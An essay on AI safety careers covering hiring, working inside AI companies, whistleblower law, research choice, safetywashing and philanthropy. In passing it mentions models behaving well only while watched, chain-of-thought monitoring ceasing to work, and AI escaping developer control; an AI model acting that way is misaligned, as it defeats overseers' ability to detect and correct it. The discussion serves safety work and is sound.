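Work trials seem to be the best way to choose among unfamiliar candidates. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes one organisation that found people with impressive CVs were "surprisingly underperformant" when given real tasks, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. But testing can take too much of applicants' time. One senior applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, with a work trial as well as two tests that took eight hours. If 500 people each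 spend four hours applying for one job, the 499 who miss out have spent 1,996 hours between them. Employers can cut this waste by keeping the first form very short, testing only the finalists at length and paying them for it.

A short contract is a more natural trial. Mark Aiken, commenting on Marais's article, suggested hiring outsiders for defined projects such as writing a communications strategy or streamlining recruitment. The organisation gets something it can use, and both sides find out whether they want to continue. Short contracts work less well for research, where a newcomer may need months before producing anything.

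An employer can hire faster without lowering standards by deciding beforehand what the job requires and making an offer to the first candidate who meets every requirement. One interviewee, a technology worker, had seen large companies do this well. This approach suits jobs like bookkeeping or event management. But for a research director, the best candidate may be several times as valuable as an adequate one, so a longer search can be worthwhile.

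Employers should be more willing to relax tests of whether a candidate belongs. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that really measured whether applicants had attended the right events and knew the community's vocabulary. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, said several people had told her that former officials were too rigid for AI safety. She pointed out that public health staff constantly make decisions with too little information.

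There are arguments for hiring insiders. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, explained in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that it was "so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Training programmes also worry that fellows will take their new skills to companies racing to build more powerful AI. This worry is reasonable for machine learning researchers, but much less so for office managers.

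Insularity later harms the quality of the work. Readers of Transformer complained that outsiders struggled even after getting a job, and one wrote that people who didn't share "the doom thinking" came to feel "crazy or ostracized". Anonymous comments can't show how common this is. But an organisation where everyone already agrees about the danger is less likely to notice when its evidence is weak, and a sceptical colleague could help.

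Newcomers also include governments, newspapers and universities. One proposal in 2023 was that people already established in AI safety should spend more time helping these institutions do useful work, even if their own work suffered somewhat. The reasons given were that early choices are hard to reverse and that the small community which had worried about AI for years would soon lose influence. Under the proposal, that community would answer criticism seriously, explain existing research without jargon, and learn from newcomers' objections. One sympathetic reader doubted that "guide" was the right word for this role, since governments and journalists would have ideas of their own.

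The proposal makes more sense now that legislators are asking for briefings, but the people best able to give them are often senior staff who already have too little time to supervise. Some of the professionals from government, law and communications who are struggling to enter the field could do much of this work, with an experienced researcher checking the facts.

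## Working inside an AI company

Many jobs that could reduce AI risk are at the companies creating it, and people worried about the risk have argued for years over whether to take them. Those who take one then have to decide whether to object when the company does something they consider dangerous, and when to leave.

### Whether to join

80,000 Hours has recommended some of these jobs since 2023, with a warning to take care. Critics complained that its job board also listed posts in product engineering and IT support, which help a company grow but do little for safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is stricter, thinks a person worried about extinction can reasonably do real safety work at a company they have looked into, but shouldn't help build more powerful models to gain influence or experience.

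The usual argument for joining an AI company is that employees can influence it. As Wiblin argued in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, many people at these firms want to do the right thing, and the firms fear that staff will decide they work for the bad guys and leave. People with influence can also criticise publicly. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and still argued in November that AI development should probably slow down now, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). But a new employee has much less influence than a board member.

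Another attraction is that staff see unreleased models and internal failures. Outsiders now see some of this too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, although Anthropic redacted much of the resulting report. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they worried about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Evaluators may therefore be unable to publish something important they learn, but employees have the same problem.

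The main argument against joining is that the work may bring dangerous AI sooner, though how much sooner depends on the job. Suppose dangerous AI is two years away and one more researcher speeds up the whole field by 0.1%. That brings the date forward by about 17 hours, or by less than two hours if the runner-up for the job would have been 90% as good. An irreplaceable researcher with a hundred times the effect would bring it forward by about ten weeks. These numbers are invented, but based on them, the objection seems serious for a few exceptional people and weak for most others.

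Safety staff can also make a company look more careful than it is. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he said the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Leike then joined Anthropic, as did OpenAI cofounder John Schulman, so Leike's complaint was about OpenAI rather than AI companies in general.

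The job can also affect the person doing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, later described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish (The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*). Employees' judgement can change more gradually if they would lose shares by leaving early or if their colleagues all think alike.

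Joining an AI company makes most sense for people who would work directly on safety, security or testing, and who could afford to leave. Spending two years learning before switching to safety is a poor plan for anyone who expects safety work there to be useful for only one. Before accepting, an applicant should ask to see the confidentiality agreement and the dates on which their shares vest (become theirs to keep). It also helps to write down which company actions would make them resign, and to give a copy to a friend who works elsewhere.

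### Speaking up

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense was pressing AI companies to relax their limits on military use. More than 100 Google AI employees asked their chief scientist to rule out both surveillance of American citizens and autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight. Nearly 50 OpenAI and 175 Google employees made similar demands in an open letter, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*.

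OpenAI then agreed a contract allowing "all lawful use" of its AI, and within days added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* describes public criticism from staff, along with leaks to the press and users switching to Anthropic's Claude. Staff probably deserve some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. Altman told a staff meeting that "you don't get to weigh in" on particular military operations, according to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt.

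The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July was milder. Its text, republished by Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. The letter says society may therefore need "the option to buy time". The Decoder noted that the signatories disagreed about much else.

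On the first day 1,134 people signed, nearly a quarter of them (267) anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter asked nobody to stop anything, and several of the signatories' own bosses had signed it. Some of those who withheld their names may dislike publicity, but others presumably thought that openly signing even this letter could harm their careers.

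The letter had some visible effects. Zvi reported that OpenAI, as a company, endorsed its aim. A week later Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, cited it when he called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which the signatories had not requested (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In September Amodei used the letter's phrase in the title of his plan.

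The letter is harder to credit with changing what companies did. Axios reported that Altman had already paused OpenAI's model training because of the Hugging Face breach. Two weeks before the letter, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a body to test frontier models. Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that three weeks after the letter, companies still had no formal agreement to slow down.

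### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, for which OpenAI had let METR examine internal records.

According to an NPR report, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and he denied sharing any company secrets. Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, Balesni, Korbak and a third dismissed employee urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators and warned that their dismissal had frightened former colleagues.

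OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

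Wiblin suspects a pretext, because OpenAI gave each researcher a different, weak reason in simultaneous meetings. He also mentions a Wall Street Journal report suggesting that the dismissals began with a leak investigation. The report fits OpenAI's account better than his, but a company can also use a leak investigation to get rid of people it finds awkward. An outsider can't tell which happened without seeing the evidence.

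The researchers' worry about evaluators has not come true so far. By November OpenAI had taken on new evaluators who were "somewhat embedded" in the company, as Zvi put it in *AI #195*. OpenAI had promised this in September, before the dismissals, so the protest may have made no difference. Any effect on how willing the remaining staff are to speak is much harder to observe.

### Google DeepMind's ban on criticism

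On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned from Google DeepMind over Google's military work. She said her contract barred her from ever criticising Google. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior scientist who had also just quit, published the clause from his own agreement. Dozens of staff discussed it on an internal messaging platform, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

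A summary from 80,000 Hours (2026) called such clauses "fresh", but Kirsch had signed his in 2024. Google responded on 30 October, when an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google did not change existing contracts, but on 3 November a spokesperson said it had "recently" removed the ban on criticism after employment from contracts for new hires.

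This is the clearest case in 2026 of staff getting a result. Kirsch had complained through a formal disclosure in September and nothing had changed, but Google made concessions within two weeks of the clause becoming public. The word "recently" makes it unclear whether Google changed the new contracts before or after the publicity.

OpenAI had made a similar retreat in 2024, when it told current and former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whatever they had signed. Kokotajlo had already given up his shares there so that he could criticise the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people may have signed agreements that banned them from criticising the company or revealing the agreement. Silence from a company's former staff is therefore poor evidence that they have no complaints.

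### What the law protects

People often call anyone who warns the public a whistleblower, but the law protects only certain people who tell certain things to certain recipients. An employee of a frontier AI company in California can check their position under SB 53 in this order:

1. **The person.** SB 53's protection for disclosures covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor or an engineer working on advertising may fall outside it.
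2. **The information.** The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Roughly, that means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The AI would have to contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.
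3. **The recipient.** The employee can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates on what they have done about a report.
4. **The remedy.** If the company retaliates, the employee must show that the disclosure contributed to its decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

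Journalists, social media and outside evaluators are not on the list of recipients. Even if Korbak's account is entirely right, SB 53 might not protect him for what he told METR, though it could have protected him if he had raised the same concern with a manager. An older California law protects a much wider range of employees, but mainly when they report something they reasonably believe to be illegal.

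Federal law has the same gap. The 2024 "right to warn" letter from AI company staff, quoted by The Hill, complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the staff were not yet regulated. Staff can report suspected securities fraud to the financial regulator, including some cases where a company misleads investors about safety. Senators from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, and 80,000 Hours still listed such protection in November 2026 among the measures that the new Congress could pass.

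In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. To qualify, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health and safety or another failure listed in the Act. The rules are stricter for telling a journalist than for telling an employer or regulator. General criticism of Google's military contracts may not qualify, so the Act does not make the DeepMind clause harmless.

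Anyone considering a disclosure should therefore first see an employment lawyer who does not work for the company. US federal law allows staff to share trade secrets with a lawyer in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. The lawyer can work out who the employee can disclose to with legal protection, whether they may keep any documents, and how long they have to file a retaliation claim, which is only 30 days under some US laws. Copying files before seeing the lawyer is risky because it can give the company a separate, lawful reason to dismiss the employee.

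### Leaving

Jacob Coxon disclosed no wrongdoing. He told the television host Jon Stewart that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he worried the race pushes companies to skip oversight. RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, though RadarOnline is an entertainment site, so the timing needs some caution. He kept his shares in OpenAI and, as Zvi noted, later pledged to donate his equity. Giving up money made it harder to dismiss him as self-interested, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

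Coxon's resignation clearly drew the attention of the public and Congress, but its effect on the companies is less certain. OpenAI had published several worried blog posts the weekend before, and the journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, was about to send out a column urging readers to take them seriously when Coxon posted (Newton, *The AI safety vibe shift*, 2026). Amodei announced his plan five days after the resignation but gave other reasons for it. Zvi, in *The Curve Bends You*, credits the breach, Coxon and other events together, which seems right. Without Coxon, company leaders might have made similar statements that autumn, but probably to a much smaller audience.

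Few people who resign can expect such an audience. Kokotajlo said in August 2024 that only about 16 of roughly 30 OpenAI staff working on the safety of very advanced AI remained. He said the others had not coordinated and were "individually giving up". OpenAI closed the Superalignment team. By contrast, when the board removed Altman in November 2023, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding his return, and he was back within days. Those employees were defending a popular boss and the value of their own shares, so a protest that would cost them money might attract far fewer. Still, a joint threat to leave by people a company needs would probably influence it more than separate resignations.

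Staff have started to organise. Pamela Mishkin set up the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff for employees of several companies who want their chief executives to keep the promises they made in September, and Cassie Pritchard is trying to form a labour union focused on safety, according to Astral Codex Ten. American unions bargain over pay and working conditions, so an employer could usually refuse to negotiate about when to release a model. But a union could ask for a rule that the company must show good cause before dismissing anyone. Most American employees lack this protection, which might have forced OpenAI to show its evidence to a neutral arbitrator.

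### Reassessing a job after autumn 2026

On 22 October Rob Wiblin asked all staff at AI companies to reconsider whether their current role was their best chance to help, and to move if it wasn't. He was speaking to people who, like Anthropic's Jack Clark, think AI could take over AI research as early as 2027.

Wiblin offered eight ways in which he thought the situation had changed, all of them debatable by his own account. 80,000 Hours summarises them:

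- Reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour will probably stop working without a big push to preserve it.
- Patching the visible signs of a deep problem achieves little if nobody is solving the problem itself.
- Safety tests need to become much more credible, or they will mislead the public.
- Making models more capable looks worse than before, especially if it helps AI to automate AI research.
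- Purely commercial work needs less and less help.
- Pacing the frontier is necessary, and working on it is a large new opportunity.
- Staff have a shrinking period in which to organise and influence events.
- Some jobs outside the companies are newly worth considering.

The point about organising follows from the forecast, because a company will lose less when its researchers walk out if AI does most of the research. The advice on commercial work is more doubtful for people who would use the job to argue for caution, since Wiblin himself wants more staff to object from inside. If, after a year or two, they can't name a decision they have changed there, staying for the sake of influence is hard to justify.

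An internal transfer is often the option that requires giving up the least. An engineer who makes training faster could ask to work on security, or on tools for checking that rival companies have slowed down. They would keep their access and still use most of what they know. If the company refuses, they can look for an outside job before resigning. They should have a lawyer read any exit agreement before signing it, because it may restrict what they can say afterwards.

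## Choosing research that adds something

A researcher who moves into safety work, from inside an AI company or outside it, still has to pick a project, and many other people are picking one at the same time. Four checks can save months of wasted work:

1. Search for who is already working on the question, and how.
2. Ask what decision the answer would change.
3. Find out when someone has to make that decision.
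4. Ask whether an AI system will soon produce the answer cheaply.

### Who else is working on it

Published papers show what other groups were doing some months ago, so a search should end with emails to the two or three closest groups. Directories are less useful than they look. Dickens's report, for example, covers 34 areas and 77 organisations but examines only two areas closely: advocacy and the effects of AI on animals. He left out technical research partly because many funders were already searching for neglected ideas there. Those funders' calls for proposals are a better starting point for a technical researcher, though other newcomers read them too.

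Suppose five teams are working on a question and each has a 30% chance of answering it before a sixth team could. The chance that none does is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If the sixth team also has a 30% chance of success, it has about a 5% chance of supplying an answer that nobody else would have found, compared with 30% if it were the only team working on the question.

This assumes that the teams succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely if they all use the same method. Suppose there is an even chance that the method cannot answer the question at all, and that each team has a 60% chance of success if it can. Each team's overall chance is still 30%, but the chance that all five fail is now about 51%. A sixth team using the same method would find an answer that the other five missed only 0.3% of the time, because if five teams have failed, the method almost certainly cannot answer the question.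 A sixth team with an unrelated method and its own 30% chance would do so about 15% of the time. So a question that many teams are working on can still be a good choice for someone with a different method.

Repeating work can also be valuable when the first result is shaky. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, describes an apparent trade-off among seven models. Those that rarely raised false alarms on R-Judge, a test of spotting risky behaviour, tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model refuses harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64, but with only seven models, a correlation that strong turns up by chance more than one time in ten. Repeating the comparison with 18 models was useful because the larger sample showed almost no correlation (+0.02).

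Checking a test that other people rely on may do more good than inventing another. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, notes that several of the most-cited benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent audits.

### What the answer would change, and by when

Thinking Machines, an AI company, releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The open questions in its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) include whether removing hazardous material from training data makes a model less able to help with dangerous work, or whether the model learns the same things from what gets through the filter. Either answer would help a developer preparing a release decide whether to pay for filtering or spend the money on another safeguard.

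Before starting a project, a researcher can write one sentence for each plausible result, naming a person or organisation and what they would do in response. If the sentences all describe the same action, the project probably isn't worth months of work. This check is too strict for basic research, whose eventual users may not exist yet, but most newcomers' first projects are not basic research.

Research is also more useful if it arrives before the decision it could inform. A paper submitted on 2 November 2026 to the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, will be accepted or rejected on 1 February 2027 and, if accepted, presented in June. A company choosing safeguards for a model it plans to release in January needs the findings sooner, in a two-page memo with the data attached, and the paper can follow.

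### What AI already does cheaply

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the best recent measure of how well AI can do research. It was designed to test the ability to design experiments and interpret the results separately from the ability to write code. The AI model under test described each experiment in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 (a chip widely used in AI research) and reported the results. The first model then designed the next experiment. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on the chip and five days in all.

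The eight tasks ranged from choosing training data to making a model resist hostile prompts, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept them secret so that models could not have seen the answers. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts worked under the same limits with the same coding AI, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

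Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

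Waiting for the next model is worthwhile only if nobody needs the answer sooner and the researcher has something better to do in the meantime, such as working out exactly what to measure. Suppose a project needs eight months of experiments at today's speed, the experiments determine how long it takes, and their speed doubles smoothly every three months. A researcher who starts now and keeps switching to the newest model finishes after about 4.5 months. One who waits three months before doing the same finishes after about 5.8 months, having worked for only 2.8 of them. Waiting therefore delays the answer by about six weeks and saves about seven weeks of work.

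Few real projects will speed up this much, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick, clear scoring, and most safety questions have no agreed score. When they hid the scoring rule on four tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts did not face the harder version.

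The transcripts also show a weakness in Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated experiments to check its results. The strongest human competitors first measured how much results varied from one run to the next, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anyone supervising AI-run experiments should therefore insist on repeats.

Originality is harder to judge from these results. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI to classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. But none of the experts' submissions had one either.

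### What stays scarce

TasteVal gave everyone the problem to solve. *TastyBench*, another attempt to measure research ability, uses the term "strategic taste" for choosing the problem, and people in AI safety often disagree about which choices are better. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of safety research proposals, looking for pairs where experienced researchers agreed on the better one. Even so, it estimates that another researcher would agree with the benchmark's choice only 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A newcomer should therefore ask several senior people about a project before dropping it. Agreement among researchers also doesn't show that they are right, because nobody has carried out both proposals in each pair to see which was more useful.

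Checking results takes expert time too. In autumn 2026 AI systems disproved three widely believed conjectures about how fast computers can solve certain problems, which made three chapters of a new textbook obsolete, according to Computational Complexity's *A More Impressive Use of AI then Proving the Unique Game Conjecture* (2026). Dana Moshkovitz, who had studied a fourth conjecture since about 2009, spent nearly all her time for weeks trying to understand OpenAI's proof of it, with help from leading colleagues and an AI model, according to her husband (Aaronson, 2026, *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*). AI safety may need even more of this careful reading, because a computer can certify that a proof is correct but not that a safety experiment measured the right thing.

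Researchers outside AI companies also lack access to unreleased models and to enough computing power, so they should arrange both before committing to a project that depends on them. Their advantage is independence, because someone who distrusts an AI company has little reason to accept a reassuring result from that company's own AI, however good the experiment.

### More papers than anyone can read

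If AI can run experiments and write them up, the number of papers will grow faster than the number of people able to judge them. Theoretical computer science has already had to respond. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools let people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The organisers introduced these rules for 2027 as experiments:

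| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| No author may appear on more than five submissions | To keep the number of papers low enough for the committee to discuss them |
| Authors give their names | Authors should stand behind their work, and the committee can find reviewers without conflicts of interest more easily |
| Every submission is public | Authors will finish their papers first, and reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality |
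| Authors send a 20–30 minute video | To check that they understand the result and can present it |
| Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose substantive use | AI should support people's judgement without replacing it |

STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665. The rules may have prevented a larger rise, but a limit per author doesn't stop many new authors from submitting one paper each. The video requirement may be more useful. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members, but they need to watch only the doubtful ones.

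Other conferences are under similar pressure. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then 60,000 in two years, and AISTATS now limits each author to 12 submissions.

AI safety has a version of this problem too. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, is one of its most popular branches. A workshop on the subject received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The share with a single author rose from 9% to 24%. In 2026 the organisers rejected 59 papers before review for incomprehensible abstracts or egregiously fabricated references. Some of the growth in submissions came from the field getting larger, so these figures don't show how much AI caused.

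Software that detects AI-written text flagged little in the workshop's best papers and much more in the rejected ones. It measures only writing style, so it can also flag good research by someone who used AI to improve their English. Some reviewers used AI too, and on the 24 heavily AI-written papers that had both human and AI-written reviews, the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. Authors who rely on AI reviewers may therefore be told that a weak paper is good.

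Some of the penalties apply only to carelessness. arXiv, the free site where most AI researchers post their papers, announced a one-year ban for authors who leave clear signs of unchecked AI writing, such as a chatbot's offer to make changes, according to Maruccia (2026). A dull or mistaken paper without such signs would not trigger the ban.

Researchers can hold themselves to a stricter standard by not submitting a project until they can explain it for 20 minutes without notes. Before each experiment, they can also write down what result they expect and what would make them stop. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often began doing this unprompted. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the uncertainty range included no gain.

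### Safetywashing

A project can be original, careful and correct and still add nothing to safety, because it improves something that would have improved anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to presenting work as safety research when it does no more for safety than for a model's other abilities, and tested how easily this could happen with the benchmarks of the time.

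They first took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and reduced each model's results to one number:

capability score = B · PC₁

B is the table of test scores, adjusted so that each test has the same average and spread. PC₁, the first principal component, is the set of weights that best captures how the models differ. Applying these weights to a model's scores gives a single number, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and 0% means the rankings are unrelated.

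The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena. Both benchmarks measure how well a model's answers match people's preferences, which many AI companies treated as part of alignment. The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. By this measure, a company could have trained a larger model, seen its MT-Bench score rise and announced progress on alignment.

A high correlation suggests that the property will improve with ordinary commercial progress, so a safety researcher working on it will probably add little. The property can still be important, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is safer in many uses. Ren and colleagues also warned that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

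The models in that study are now obsolete. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found a further difficulty. Capability tests with the same label usually ranked models in a similar order, but safety tests with the same label often did not. This may only be because a word like "safety" covers several different things. Even then, a good score on one safety test is weak evidence of how a model would do on the others, and a company could publish only the most flattering score.

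Some safety scores can get worse as models improve. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which knows far more than GPT-2 and so could produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not.

To guard against safetywashing, a researcher can test the same model with and without the proposed method, using at least two safety tests and a general capability test. If the safety scores rise while the capability score stays level, the method has probably added something. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, for example, reports that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than greater general capability alone would predict.

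### Openings for people from other fields

People trained in other fields are more likely to bring a method unlike those already in use to a crowded question, and several programmes now recruit them. One is Jacob Tsimerman's new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July and then took leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026). The institute plans to bring mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with developers of advanced models and look for precise ways to measure AI risks. It has an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving and hopes to have 30 to 100 mathematicians by September 2027.

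Astral Codex Ten called this work "un-automatable". That is more plausible for the step before the proofs, which is turning a vague worry, such as a model behaving well only while people are watching, into a statement precise enough to prove or refute. It is hard to believe for the proofs themselves, since AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Mathematicians who come for the earlier step can expect to spend a lot of time with engineers and not much on proofs.

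Efforts to bring researchers from other fields into AI safety began before the current wave of attention. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute held a six-week *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* in November and December 2025 for mathematicians who wanted to contribute. In Britain, Irving (2025) invited cognitive scientists and neuroscientists to apply to the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which offered grants and computing power.

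Researchers who have a question but no computing power can apply to Thinking Machines for up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. The credits are for Tinker, the company's service for adapting models. The company has an interest in showing that open-weight models can be safe, but its list of questions includes some whose answers could be awkward for it, such as how quickly a determined attacker could remove a model's safeguards. Applicants should still ask whether they may publish results that embarrass the company.

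It is too early to tell whether any of these programmes work, and the number of people they attract will be weak evidence. Better evidence for the institute would be a company or outside evaluator using one of its methods to make a decision, or people who have never worked there solving a problem its mathematicians stated. The institute could also count how many visitors still work on safety a year after going home, and compare that with the figure for applicants who narrowly missed a place. For the credits, it would be useful to know how many results another group could reproduce and how many projects would have gone ahead without the money.

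### The case for slow work

These checks favour projects with a deadline and a known user. If everyone applied them, almost nobody would work on ideas that take years. A writer for ChinaTalk recalled that when they became interested in AI safety in 2019, ideas that are now fairly mainstream sounded like science fiction. Independent groups in the West could pursue them because a young researcher could join a small nonprofit and spend years on something that neither Washington nor an AI company thought important. Such work is much rarer in China, because most safety research there happens in state-backed institutes with other duties, and independent groups have almost no money. The 2019 example leaves out the unfashionable ideas that went nowhere, so it makes this kind of research look a little more successful than it was.

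Dickens argues the opposite about policy research. Ideally, he writes, a field would spend 10 to 20 years developing its ideas and then campaign for the ones that experts agreed on, but by then it would probably be too late. The same objection applies to slow technical work. If a theory needs five years to become useful, and a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance of having that long, the theory must do more than three times as much good as a quick project that is sure to arrive in time to be the better choice.

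If AI soon becomes good enough at mathematics to work out the consequences of a good definition in days, someone who has spent years finding the right definition could have something usable much earlier than the past pace of research suggests. This gives people who already have a promising start a reason to keep working on foundations. It helps beginners less, because they may need years to learn enough to recognise the right definition.

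## Giving money when money is plentiful

Far more people can now afford to fund research, both slow and quick. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Most of that money has not reached anyone yet, so a donor choosing what to fund in 2027 has to guess how much will come and who will get it.

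### Promises and payments

Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at that valuation, into a Public Benefit Fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the fund's shares will not go to lobbying or political giving, so some kinds of advocacy could stay short of money however large the fund becomes. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds 26% of the company. Olson values this stake at $130 billion, while others use different valuations of OpenAI and put it at up to $220 billion.

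Actual payments are far smaller. The OpenAI Foundation pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026. In October it announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that provide community services, arts and local journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Those grants may do good, but they don't fund AI safety work. Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving, by far the largest AI safety funder, estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that funders directed hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety in 2025 and would direct more than $1 billion in 2026.

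Anthropic's 5,300 employees may also become important donors, but not at once. They could sell 10% of their shares at the listing and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they must schedule each sale at least 30 days ahead, and many must schedule at least 60 days ahead. The founders are excluded from the first lock-up releases, and the largest release comes in spring 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. A charity that needs funding in January should not count on this money.

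The best-known forecast of what all this will add up to is by Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. In May, Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added three sums:

- OpenAI Foundation: $850 billion × 26% ≈ $220 billion
- Anthropic's founders: $900 billion × 13% × 80% ≈ $90 billion
- Anthropic's staff: about $60 billion

The total is $370 billion, so donors would give $37 billion a year if they spent 10% of it annually. Ransohoff's upper figure of about $100 billion a year assumes that both companies double in value and donors spend 15%. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, uses a figure of about $40 billion but warns in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that the range of possible outcomes is very wide.

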